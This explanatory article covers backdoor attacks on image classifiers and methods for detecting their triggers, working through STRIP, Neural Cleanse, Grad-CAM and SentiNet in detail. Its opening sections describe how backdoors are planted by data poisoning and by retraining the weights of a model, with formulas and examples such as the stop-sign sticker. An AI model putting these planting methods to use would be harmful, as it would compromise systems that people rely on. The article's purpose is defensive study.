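# Detecting backdoor triggers by measuring how much image regions influence a classifier

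## Backdoor triggers and the argument for inspecting regions

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives the attacker's chosen label when a picture contains a secret pattern called the trigger, which can be as simple as a sticker on a road sign. One family of defences checks each incoming picture for a trigger by searching for a small region that influences the classifier's answer far more than a region of its size should. Whether this search makes sense depends on what triggers are like and what information and tools the defender has.

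### What a classifier returns

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number, a class score, for each class it can name. Usually a last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the output for a picture $x$ as a list $f(x)$ with one entry per class. The label is the class with the highest entry:

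$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

The confidence is the highest entry in the classifier's output. A classifier for three kinds of road sign might return 0.96 for stop, 0.03 for speed limit and 0.01 for warning. Its label is then "stop" and its confidence is 96%.

The classifier's output depends on its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. During training, an algorithm goes through a large collection of labelled pictures and changes the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to the correct labels. Someone then measures accuracy on pictures kept out of training. This test covers only the kinds of picture in the held-out set, so it can miss a backdoor if none of those pictures contains the trigger.

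### The stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave what became the standard example in *BadNets*. They used a network that finds and classifies road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera, and 8,612 images of U.S. signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied stop sign pictures, added an image of a sticker to the sign in each copy, and relabeled the copies "speed limit". The sticker was about the size of a Post-it note, and they tried three designs. They then trained the network on both the originals and the copies.

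| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Clean accuracy is the share of pictures without the trigger that the network classifies correctly, here averaged over the three classes. Attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures that it assigns to the target class, the label the attacker wants. The bomb-sticker backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. But a customer has no clean version of the network to compare it with, and would probably accept an overall accuracy of 87%. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

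This way of planting a backdoor is called data poisoning. Guo and colleagues describe the stamping step with a mask $m$, a grid that holds a one wherever the trigger goes and a zero everywhere else. If $v$ is the trigger pattern, the poisoned picture $\tilde{x}$ has the pixels

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = m_{ij}\,v_{ij} + (1 - m_{ij})\,x_{ij}$$

which gives the trigger's pixel under the mask and the original pixel everywhere else.

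An attacker can poison data without changing the training algorithm, by slipping altered images into a dataset that someone else will train on.

The other way to insert a backdoor is to modify the weights of a trained network. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) did this to a face recognition network without any of its training data. They chose a small area of the image and a few of the network's internal units, then created a trigger by adjusting the pixels in that area until those units responded as strongly as possible. They also synthesised a stand-in picture for each person the network could name. They retrained the later layers on these pictures, using the correct name for each picture without the trigger and the target's name for each picture with it. The attack took minutes to hours. Before the attack, the network gave arbitrary names to two celebrities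 who were not in its training set, with confidences of 0.33 and 0.05. Afterwards, it identified faces with the trigger as the actor A.J. Buckley, with a confidence of at least 0.83. Researchers often call a network altered in this way a trojaned model.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two newer routes. A backdoor can come with a compromised pre-trained component, or an attacker can activate one by flipping a single bit in the memory of the machine that runs the model. Retraining a model for a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored network to Swedish road signs, it classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

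### The defender's situation

Suppose a carmaker buys the sign classifier from a supplier and never sees the training pictures. It has the model, a modest set of pictures it trusts to be clean, and the stream of images from the camera. For each camera image, it has to decide whether to act on the classifier's label.

The carmaker also does not know what the trigger looks like. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP* that it can have any shape, colours, size and position, and that an attacker is very unlikely to provide examples of it. The check must also be fast, because it runs on every image and the car cannot wait long for each decision.

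A defender's options depend on their access to the model. A defender who has downloaded the model file has white-box access, and can read the weights and internal activations and compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a pixel or an internal value changed slightly. A defender who rents the classifier over the internet has black-box access, and can only submit pictures and read the outputs.

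### Other places to look

Someone who holds the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record, for each picture $x_i$ in a class, the vector of activations $R(x_i)$ in a late layer. They subtract the class average $\bar{R}$, find the direction $u$ along which the vectors vary most, and score each picture by $\left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot u\right)^2$. Poisoned pictures tend to score high because the trigger shifts their vectors in the same direction. The defender deletes the top scorers and retrains the network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, 250 poisoned pictures were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time, and the filter often removed all of them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed another such search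 in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Recent papers still use the spectral method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to data that many participants hold separately while training one shared model. The carmaker can't use these methods because it has no training data to filter.

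It could examine the model instead. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut: a small change to any picture is enough to push it into the target class, whereas other classes take a large one. So for every class $t$ they search for the smallest pattern that sends clean pictures there, by minimising

$$\ell\big(t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

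over a set of clean pictures $x$. Here $A$ stamps the pattern $\Delta$ onto the picture through the mask $m$, $\ell$ measures how far the output is from class $t$, and the last term penalises large masks. They tune $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures. If the pattern for one class turns out abnormally small compared with the rest, that class is probably the target and the pattern approximates the trigger. The test separated all six backdoored models in their main experiment from their clean counterparts. It is slow (5.2 hours for a face recognition network with 1,283 names), but it has to run only once per model. The idea has lasted. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, still look for the class that an unusually small change can reach, except that they make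 the change to the network's internal representation and leave the pixels alone. The verdict in both cases concerns the model. Whether the picture now in front of the camera contains a trigger is a separate matter.

STRIP does judge single pictures, and it needs only black-box access. Gao and colleagues blend the incoming picture with $N$ clean pictures drawn at random, run the classifier on every blend, and measure how much the predictions vary by their average entropy:

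$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} f_k(x^{(n)})\,\log_2 f_k(x^{(n)})$$

where $x^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th blend. A clean handwritten 8 blended with other digits gives all sorts of answers, so the entropy is high. An 8 with the trigger, a white square in the corner, came out as 7, the target class, whatever they blended it with. Low entropy therefore points to a trigger. The defender sets the threshold from clean pictures alone. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square, and none of the triggered pictures in the tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Because the blending disturbs the whole picture at once, a trigger that covers the entire image does not escape it. For the same reason, the result contains no information about where in the picture the trigger is.

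### The argument for looking at regions

Searching incoming pictures for the trigger itself seemed unpromising at first. Wang and colleagues considered it and set it aside, because a trigger can take any shape and hide in a corner. The way round this objection is to ignore what a region looks like and measure what it does to the prediction. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, took this way with a detector that cuts out suspect regions and pastes them onto other images. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

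1. The trigger occupies a small contiguous region of the image.
2. That region decides the prediction.
3. The region has the same effect on other images.
4. Ordinary image regions rarely do all of this.

Therefore a region that does all of this is probably a trigger.

Each of these assumptions was reasonable for the attacks of 2017 to 2019, though attackers have since built triggers that violate one or another of them.

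Small triggers in one piece, such as stickers, suited an attacker who wanted to work in the physical world. A physical trigger has to survive changes of distance, angle and lighting. A bold patch remains visible to the camera, but a faint disturbance spread over the whole image would be lost in the camera's noise. The triggers that researchers tested were also small and in one piece. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, they covered about 1% of the image for the poisoned models and 7% for the trojaned ones, and Guo and colleagues record a pair of black-framed glasses as the trigger in a 2017 attack on face recognition. Chou and colleagues call such attacks localized.

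The trigger region decides the prediction because of how poisoning works. In the sign classifier's training set, a stop sign appears with the label "stop", and the same sign with a sticker appears with the label "speed limit". The sticker is the only difference between the two pictures, so the network can fit both labels only by letting the sticker override everything else about the sign. Gu and colleagues found evidence of this in one of their sign networks, where groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues created the same link deliberately by strengthening the connections between the units that their trigger activates and the output for the target label. An attacker has good reason to want a strong link, since a trigger that changed the scores only slightly would fail on any clear picture of a stop sign.

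The premise that the trigger works on other images fits what is convenient for the attacker, who makes the sticker once and cannot choose the scene in which a camera will catch it. Chou and colleagues call such a trigger universal, and Wang and colleagues include the property in their definition of a backdoor. The sticker experiment supports the premise only for other pictures of stop signs, because those were the pictures Gu and colleagues stamped to get the answer "speed limit". The STRIP paper gives evidence across classes in an example with handwritten digits, where poisoning 600 of 50,000 pictures produced a network that read 99.86% of triggered digits as a 7, whatever digit was underneath. Gao and colleagues described this as the attacker's strength and built their defence on it.

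Premise 4, which concerns clean pictures, had the least direct support. Chou and colleagues argue that a small harmless object cannot usually overwhelm a network's prediction. The letters on a stop sign may matter a great deal to the label "stop", but if they are pasted into the corner of a picture of a speed-limit sign, that sign's round or rectangular outline and large digits still outweigh them. The argument applies only to small regions, because a large one would change the prediction by covering the object underneath. The Neural Cleanse results lend some indirect support. Wang and colleagues searched for the smallest pattern that would send nearly every picture into a given class, and for ordinary classes it was usually far larger than for the attacker's target. If even a pattern designed for this purpose has to be large, a natural patch of a few hundred pixels is unlikely to have the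 same effect. There were exceptions, since the test also flagged 23 names that had no backdoor in the face recognition network with 1,283 names.

The detector misses a trigger that breaks any of premises 1 to 3 by being large, scattered, or effective on only some images. It raises a false alarm when an ordinary region behaves like a trigger, which is an exception to premise 4. The argument does not depend on how a region came to influence the classifier, so it also applies to adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker computes to fool a model that has no backdoor. Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet to catch both backdoor triggers and adversarial patches.

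## What it means for a region to influence a prediction

A region's influence is how much the classifier's output for a class depends on what the region contains. The carmaker has to measure it to check whether a region decides the prediction and whether it has the same effect in other pictures. Of the four common ways to measure influence, one uses the classifier's gradients, and the other three alter pictures and compare the outputs.

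### Four measures

Take a camera image $x$ that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and a mask $m$ that marks the suspect region.

To measure influence with gradients, the defender computes the gradient of the score for class $c$ with respect to each pixel or internal activation, without changing the picture. This requires white-box access. The resulting heatmap gives every part of the picture an influence score. One computation covers the whole picture, so the defender does not have to suspect a particular region beforehand.

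In a covering test, the defender hides the region under a plain filler $g$, such as grey, and records how far the confidence falls:

$$f_c(x) - f_c\big(m\,g + (1-m)\,x\big)$$

Sliding a grey square across the image and recording how much the classifier's score falls at each position also produces a heatmap, called an occlusion map. This method needs only black-box access to the classifier.

In an overlay test, the defender pastes the region onto $N$ clean pictures $z_1, \dots, z_N$ from other classes and computes the share that the classifier now assigns to $c$:

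$$\frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{\,i : \text{label}\big(m\,x + (1-m)\,z_i\big) = c\,\big\}$$

The defender pastes the suspect region onto clean pictures using the attacker's formula for stamping the trigger. This again requires only black-box access and the clean pictures. To check whether the region's size alone explains the effect, Chou and colleagues repeat the test with an inert pattern of the same shape, such as random noise. If the noise also disrupts the predictions, the region is probably just hiding the objects underneath.

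The last option is to replace the region with plausible content. The formula is the same as for covering, but $g$ is now an inpainted guess at what lies behind the region, such as road or the red face of a sign. This requires black-box access and an inpainting model trained on similar pictures. The result looks more natural than a picture with a grey square on it, but *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) points out that filling the gap with a generative model sacrifices precise control over the change. For example, an inpainting model given a sign reading "ST P" may well paint the O back in, and the letter will then seem to have no influence.

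### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is necessary for the prediction if covering or inpainting it changes the label. Pasting the region into other images tests whether it is sufficient to produce the label, and this test can disagree with the first.

| Region | Does covering it change the label? | Does pasting it carry the label over? |
|---|---|---|
| The only sticker on a stop sign | Yes | Yes |
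| One of two stickers that each suffice | No | Yes |
| A trigger that works only in certain surroundings | Yes | Rarely |
| A patch of empty sky | No | No |

The case of the two stickers is easy to write down. Let $a$ be 1 if the first sticker is visible and 0 if not, let $b$ do the same for the second, and suppose the score for "speed limit" is

$$s = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

With both stickers visible, $s = 1$. If the defender covers only the first, $s = \min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so the score does not fall, and covering only the second gives the same result. Each sticker gets an influence of zero, although together they are the whole reason for the label. Gradients also fail here. At $a + b = 2$ the score is saturated, meaning it has levelled off, so fading either sticker slightly does not change it. An overlay test avoids this problem because each sticker pasted alone gives $s = 1$.

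A defender can still use covering by hiding several regions at once. Testing every pair takes many runs of the classifier (a 7×7 grid has 1,176 pairs), but random combinations also work. A method called LIME divides the picture into patches, hides random subsets of them, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are visible. Each patch's weight in the formula is its influence. If LIME hides each sticker half the time, independently of the other, $s$ averages 1 when a given sticker is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, so each sticker gets a weight of 0.5.

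The opposite disagreement occurs when a trigger depends on its surroundings. Covering such a trigger where it works restores the correct label, but pasting it onto unrelated pictures might have no effect. *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tree picture with a trigger in its top right corner, which a backdoored classifier labels "forest". Moving the trigger to the bottom right changes the label back to "tree". Kumari and colleagues attribute this to links the classifier has learned between the trigger's pixels and those of the tree.

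### Grad-CAM step by step

SentiNet finds suspect regions with Grad-CAM, a gradient heatmap that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. They designed it for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place in the image. Early filters respond to simple patterns like edges, and later ones to parts of objects. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it has the most meaningful patterns whose positions are still recorded. The fully connected layers that often follow discard those positions.

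Let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$ before the network turns scores into probabilities, and let $A^j$ be the $j$-th feature map, with $Z$ cells. For every cell, the method computes the gradient of $y^c$, that is, how fast the class score would rise if the number in that cell rose. It then averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^j_{pq}}$$

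If every cell of $A^j$ rose by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, the class score would rise by about $Z\alpha_j\varepsilon$. A positive weight therefore means that the pattern counts towards the class, and a negative weight means that it counts against it. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j \alpha_j A^j\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because the regions with those values probably belong to other classes. When they kept them, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question and located objects less well.

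Here is a network with just two feature maps of four cells each:

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradients for the cells of $A^1$ are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so that their average is 0.5. Those for $A^2$ are −0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, with an average of −0.2. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix} - 0.2\begin{bmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -0.1 & -0.2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

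and after the negative values go, the heatmap is

$$L = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

All the influence is in the bottom right. In the top left cell, the first pattern contributes 0.5 in favour of the class, but the second pattern, which is strong there, contributes 0.6 against it.

The gradients in this example differed from cell to cell, but Grad-CAM used only their averages, so the positions in the heatmap come entirely from where the patterns appear. Grad-CAM in effect treats everything after the chosen layer as linear. This is exact for networks that average each feature map and add up the averages with fixed weights, and an approximation for other networks.

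The heatmap has only as many cells as the feature maps, which were 14×14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a 224×224 image, each cell covers 16×16 pixels. Many networks end in a 7×7 grid, where each cell covers 32×32 pixels. A trigger 20 pixels wide can fit inside one of those cells, so the heatmap can show roughly where it is but cannot trace its outline. To get a mask, the defender also has to choose a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when they used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects. In their examples, the heatmaps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation.

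### When a measurement misleads

A covering test relies on the label changing because part of the picture is gone, but the cover itself could also change the label. A network that has never trained on photographs with grey squares may respond to them in arbitrary ways, which Cai and colleagues describe as the main worry about tests that alter the input. One remedy, which they trace to a 2019 proposal by Hooker and colleagues, is to retrain the network on covered pictures. This can help researchers compare explanation methods, but it doesn't help the carmaker, because the retrained network would be a different one and might not have the backdoor.

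The filler used to cover part of an image can accidentally reproduce a backdoor's trigger. In the STRIP example with handwritten digits, the trigger was a white square in the corner. A defender who slid a white square over that network's pictures would add the trigger to each one on reaching the corner. Repeating the test with fillers of different colours and textures makes this less likely.

A region can also have high influence for legitimate reasons. Suppose a camera image is mostly empty road and sky, with a distant stop sign that takes up 1% of the picture. The sign rightly decides the label. Gradients should highlight it, and covering it or painting road over it would change the prediction, just as with a malicious sticker. An overlay test, which pastes the region onto clean pictures, can separate the two, but only if those pictures have prominent objects of their own. The stop sign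 probably won't change the label of a picture with a large speed-limit sign in the foreground, whereas a trigger would. On another empty road, the stop sign will correctly produce the label "stop", so the test can't distinguish it from a trigger.

### Odd-looking regions and influence functions

A region can look out of place and have no effect on the label. The trigger that Kumari and colleagues moved to the bottom right corner is an example, and it fooled several gradient methods. One was integrated gradients, which starts from a baseline picture $x'$, usually all black, changes it gradually into the real picture $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of pixel $i$ is

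$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + r(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dr$$

Integrated gradients and three refinements of it still marked the moved trigger as important, although the classifier now gave the correct label. With a black baseline, the formula also gives the black parts of a trigger a score of zero, however much they affect the prediction, because the factor in front of the integral is zero for every black pixel.

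Influence functions estimate how a prediction would differ if the model had trained without a particular example, so they measure the influence of training data rather than image regions. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) applies this kind of tracing to a backdoor. It puts a 3×3 trigger, different for each class, on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, then looks for the training pictures behind each triggered prediction. The paper's best method retrieved the poisoned pictures almost perfectly, but such a list does not show which part of a camera image caused the predicted label.

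### Testing heatmaps with planted triggers

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels the classifier used, so there is nothing to check a heatmap against. Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) avoided this problem in *What Do You See?* by planting backdoors in classifiers. In their opening example, a classifier labels a picture of a harvester "tench", a kind of fish, only because of a yellow square in the corner. A correct heatmap should highlight the square, but the heatmap in the example highlighted the hay instead.

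Lin and colleagues planted triggers in 36 classifiers, twelve each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Half of the classifiers had one target class and a greyscale square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide as the trigger. The other half had eight target classes, each with a trigger of a different colour, shape or texture. The trigger was either always in the bottom right corner or at a random position. For each classifier, they drew 100 test pictures and used those that it classified correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it.

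They compared seven explanation methods. Four rely on gradients: plain gradients, a filtered version called guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The other three hide parts of the image: occlusion, LIME, and feature ablation, which hides the blocks of a fixed grid.

For each heatmap, Lin and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted area and measured its overlap with the trigger's box by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. They then restored the original picture's pixels inside the highlighted box and counted how often the classifier predicted the correct label again, which they call the recovering rate. This is an ideal case of replacing a region with plausible content, since a real defender does not have the original pixels. They also measured how many pixels still differed from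 the original afterwards, and the computing time.

The table gives overlap and recovering rate for classifiers with one target class and the trigger in the corner.

| Network, trigger width | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 20 pixels | 0.26, 63% | 0.44, 65% | 0.56, 98% |
| VGG-16, 60 pixels | 0.22, 24% | 0.54, 45% | 0.43, 60% |
| ResNet-50, 20 pixels | 0.16, 100% | 0.50, 93% | 0.57, 97% |
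| ResNet-50, 60 pixels | 0.74, 92% | 0.54, 92% | 0.50, 81% |

Low overlap can mean that the box is too big or too small, and for a defender, too big is much better. On ResNet-50 with the small trigger, Grad-CAM's box contained the whole trigger and a lot of its surroundings, so the overlap was poor but the repair always worked. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM tended to highlight a small area inside the trigger, and the part left outside the box was enough for the attack to succeed. Even a near-perfect box can fail, as in one AlexNet example where the few trigger pixels left outside it still produced the wrong label.

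LIME did best overall, with the highest recovering rate for 14 of the 18 classifiers with eight targets and 8 of the 18 with one target. Lin and colleagues concluded that it was the only method that could reveal an entire trigger. Occlusion did worse when the trigger's position varied. For the 60-pixel trigger on VGG-16, its recovering rate was 45% in the corner and 9% at random positions, because its window moves in fixed steps and may never line up with the trigger. Feature ablation was the slowest method, taking more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

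Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, found that Lin and colleagues' scoring had distorted the ranking, mainly because it applied one fixed threshold to every heatmap. Ya and colleagues instead took as many of the brightest pixels as the trigger has and compared them with the trigger directly, without boxes. With a square trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, LIME's overlap rose from 0.002 under the old scoring to 0.979, and occlusion's from 0.437 to 0.885. Grad-CAM's fell from 0.011 to zero, and it came last in all eight comparisons. A likely reason is its coarse grid, since CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) likewise warns that choices such as how to process a heatmap after computing it can make an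 evaluation unreliable.

Ya and colleagues also doubt that a planted trigger is an exact ground truth for scoring heatmaps. They computed 1,000 other patterns for each backdoored network and found many that were far from the original trigger's position and activated the backdoor even more strongly. A network may also have learned only part of the trigger, and a heatmap that correctly highlights just that part would get a low score. When they used three of the computed patterns as triggers on CIFAR-10, LIME's overlap dropped to between 0.07 and 0.31. They address this by training the test networks so that patterns unlike the original trigger stop working. The problem matters more for ranking methods than for defenders, who only need to find whichever part of the image activates the backdoor.

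### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and let the patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in three vision transformers and three convolutional networks. The trigger was a square of 30×30 pixels, but it was not visible in the poisoned training pictures. These looked like ordinary members of the target class, but they had been adjusted so that the network's internal response to them resembled its response to a triggered picture. On the transformers, the heatmaps clearly highlighted the trigger, and Subramanya and colleagues built a defence that covers the highlighted spot. On the convolutional networks, the brightest area of the heatmap missed the trigger even when the attack succeeded.

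The type of network may not explain this, because the heatmap methods differed too. Subramanya and colleagues used Grad-CAM and a related method on the convolutional networks, but a method based on attention weights on the transformers. Their result for convolutional networks is also less encouraging than that of Lin and colleagues, who found that Grad-CAM usually covered the trigger on ResNet-50. The networks Lin and colleagues tested had trained on pictures with the trigger visible, which may have made it easier to locate.

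Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, made a more controlled comparison of 13 heatmap methods on one convolutional network and seven newer designs that use attention. They ran every method that fits each network on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and measured what share of the heatmap's total fell inside the outline of the labelled object. A random heatmap would score 0.18. Grad-CAM scored 0.58 on ResNet-50 and 0.56 on a standard vision transformer, but only 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. There, every position in the last layer draws on the whole picture, and the feature maps become too flat to show where an object is. The ranking of the methods carried over poorly between networks. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere, and between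 ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17.

These scores are based on object outlines, not planted triggers, so a heatmap scores well if it falls on the labelled object, whether or not the classifier relied on that object. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking Interpretation*, consider this a general weakness of heatmaps for single pictures. They argue that a method that starts from the label can produce the map an ideal classifier would have, even if the real one used something else. Grad-CAM's good scores are therefore weak evidence that it would find a trigger. Its bad scores are more informative, because a heatmap that scatters over the background of ordinary pictures is unlikely to locate a sticker reliably. Occlusion, which covers parts of the picture, scored better on the same networks. Nishankar and colleagues also checked how often the brightest point fell inside a box around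 the object, which a random point does 61% of the time. On the two EfficientViT models, the rates were 96% and 88% for occlusion, and 70% and 55% for Grad-CAM.

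## SentiNet: extracting a region and pasting it onto other images

A heatmap shows roughly which part of an image led to the label, but it highlights a real stop sign and a malicious sticker in the same way. SentiNet therefore uses heatmaps only to find candidate regions, then pastes each one onto other images to decide whether it is malicious. Chou and colleagues released the method in 2018 and published a shorter version at a workshop in 2020. It is still a standard reference, and *TCAP* (2026), which looks for poisoned training data in models that handle both text and images, credits it with pioneering the detection of visual triggers.

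SentiNet leaves the classifier as it is. The defender needs white-box access, to compute the heatmaps, and a set of clean pictures. For each incoming picture $x$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Classify $x$ and note the label $y$.
2. Divide $x$ into segments, classify each one, and keep the $k$ most confident classes other than $y$.
3. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for $y$ and for each of the other classes, and turn every heatmap into a mask.
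4. Subtract the masks of the other classes from the mask for $y$, which gives the candidate regions.
5. Paste each candidate onto clean pictures and count how many now get the label $y$.
6. Paste an inert pattern of the same shape onto the same pictures and average the classifier's confidence.
7. Compare the two scores with those of clean pictures.

### Proposing other classes

A backdoored network gives the attacker's label to a whole picture containing the trigger, but it may still classify the real object correctly in a piece of the picture that leaves the trigger out. SentiNet gets these pieces from selective search, an older algorithm that proposes where objects might be. The algorithm, described in *Selective Search for Object Recognition* (Uijlings, van de Sande and colleagues, 2013), divides the picture into many small regions and measures how similar each one is to its neighbours.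 It merges the two most similar regions, recalculates the similarities, and repeats until the whole picture is a single region. Regions from every stage count as possible objects, so the proposals range from small details to the entire scene.

The similarity of two neighbouring regions $r_i$ and $r_j$ is the sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

$$s(r_i, r_j) = s_{\text{colour}} + s_{\text{texture}} + s_{\text{size}} + s_{\text{fill}}$$

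The colour score adds up how much of each colour the two regions have in common. If one piece of a stop sign is 90% red and 10% white and another is 80% red and 20% white, they share 0.8 of red and 0.1 of white, so the score is 0.9. A yellow sticker next to them scores 0. The texture score does the same with the directions of edges. The size score is

$$s_{\text{size}} = 1 - \frac{\text{size}(r_i) + \text{size}(r_j)}{\text{size}(x)}$$

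and favours merging small regions first, which stops one large region from swallowing its neighbours one by one. The fill score is high when two regions fit together without gaps, as a sticker does with the sign around it. On a stop sign with a sticker, the red pieces would probably merge early and the sticker would join them later, so the list of proposals would contain the sticker alone, parts of the sign without it, and the sign as a whole.

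Uijlings and colleagues run this procedure several times with different colour representations and starting regions, then pool the results. On a standard object detection benchmark, their fast version proposed about 2,100 boxes per picture. For 98% of the objects, the overlap between at least one proposed box and the object's own box was more than half of the total area the two covered. The algorithm uses no information about object classes and has no training phase that an attacker could poison.

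SentiNet classifies all the segments and ranks the classes by confidence. It drops the label $y$, since it already has a heatmap for $y$, and keeps the top $k$ of the rest. Chou and colleagues recommend a $k$ slightly above the number of classes a typical picture contains. ImageNet pictures contain about 1.5 classes on average, so they used $k = 2$.

### Subtracting the other heatmaps

SentiNet turns each heatmap into a mask by keeping only the cells above 15% of the heatmap's maximum. Chou and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because it highlights contiguous areas. Methods that score individual pixels can produce scattered dots, which might miss parts of the trigger and would be useless for pasting. Grad-CAM also leaves the network intact, whereas class activation mapping, an earlier method, requires removing the network's last layers. When Chou and colleagues removed these layers from the face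 recognition network that Liu and colleagues had trojaned, the backdoor became undetectable because the attack relied on them.

The mask for the predicted label often covers more than the trigger. In the trojaned face network, the heatmap for the attacker's target label, "A.J. Buckley", covered both the trigger and the face under it. Chou and colleagues suggest that the backdoor works through a combination of the two. If SentiNet pasted this whole region onto another portrait, it would replace one face with another, so a changed label would be weak evidence of a trigger.

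The other classes help to separate the trigger from the face. A segment that contains the face without the trigger gets somebody else's name, and the heatmap for that name highlights the face. It tends to leave out the trigger, which usually counts against every name except Buckley's, and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. So the face appears in both masks and the trigger in only one. If $m_y$ is the mask for the predicted label and $m_p$ the mask for another class, the refined mask is

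$$m = m_y\,(1 - m_p)$$

Here is an invented example on a 4×4 grid, with the face in the middle columns and the trigger in the bottom right:

$$m_y = \begin{bmatrix} 0&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad m_p = \begin{bmatrix} 0&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad m = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The six face cells are removed and the two trigger cells remain. The cell on the left of the second row, which only the second mask contains, has no effect.

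The subtraction should also help on clean pictures. If the classifier gives two names high scores for the same ordinary face, their heatmaps overlap heavily, and the subtraction leaves only a few small regions around the edge, which are unlikely to change the label of any picture they are pasted onto. But if the heatmap for another class covers part of the trigger, the subtraction removes that part. The 2020 version of the algorithm therefore keeps the original mask as a candidate alongside the refined ones. With $k = 2$, each picture has three candidate regions.

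### The overlay test and its control

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto $N$ clean pictures, in the position it had in the original, and records the share $F$ that the classifier then labels $y$. $N$ was 100 in most of the experiments. A trigger should score high because it has the same effect on every picture. In a conference presentation, Liu and colleagues showed pictures of Michael Mando, Billy Dee Williams and Abigail Spencer, all of which the classifier labeled as A.J. Buckley once the trigger was added.

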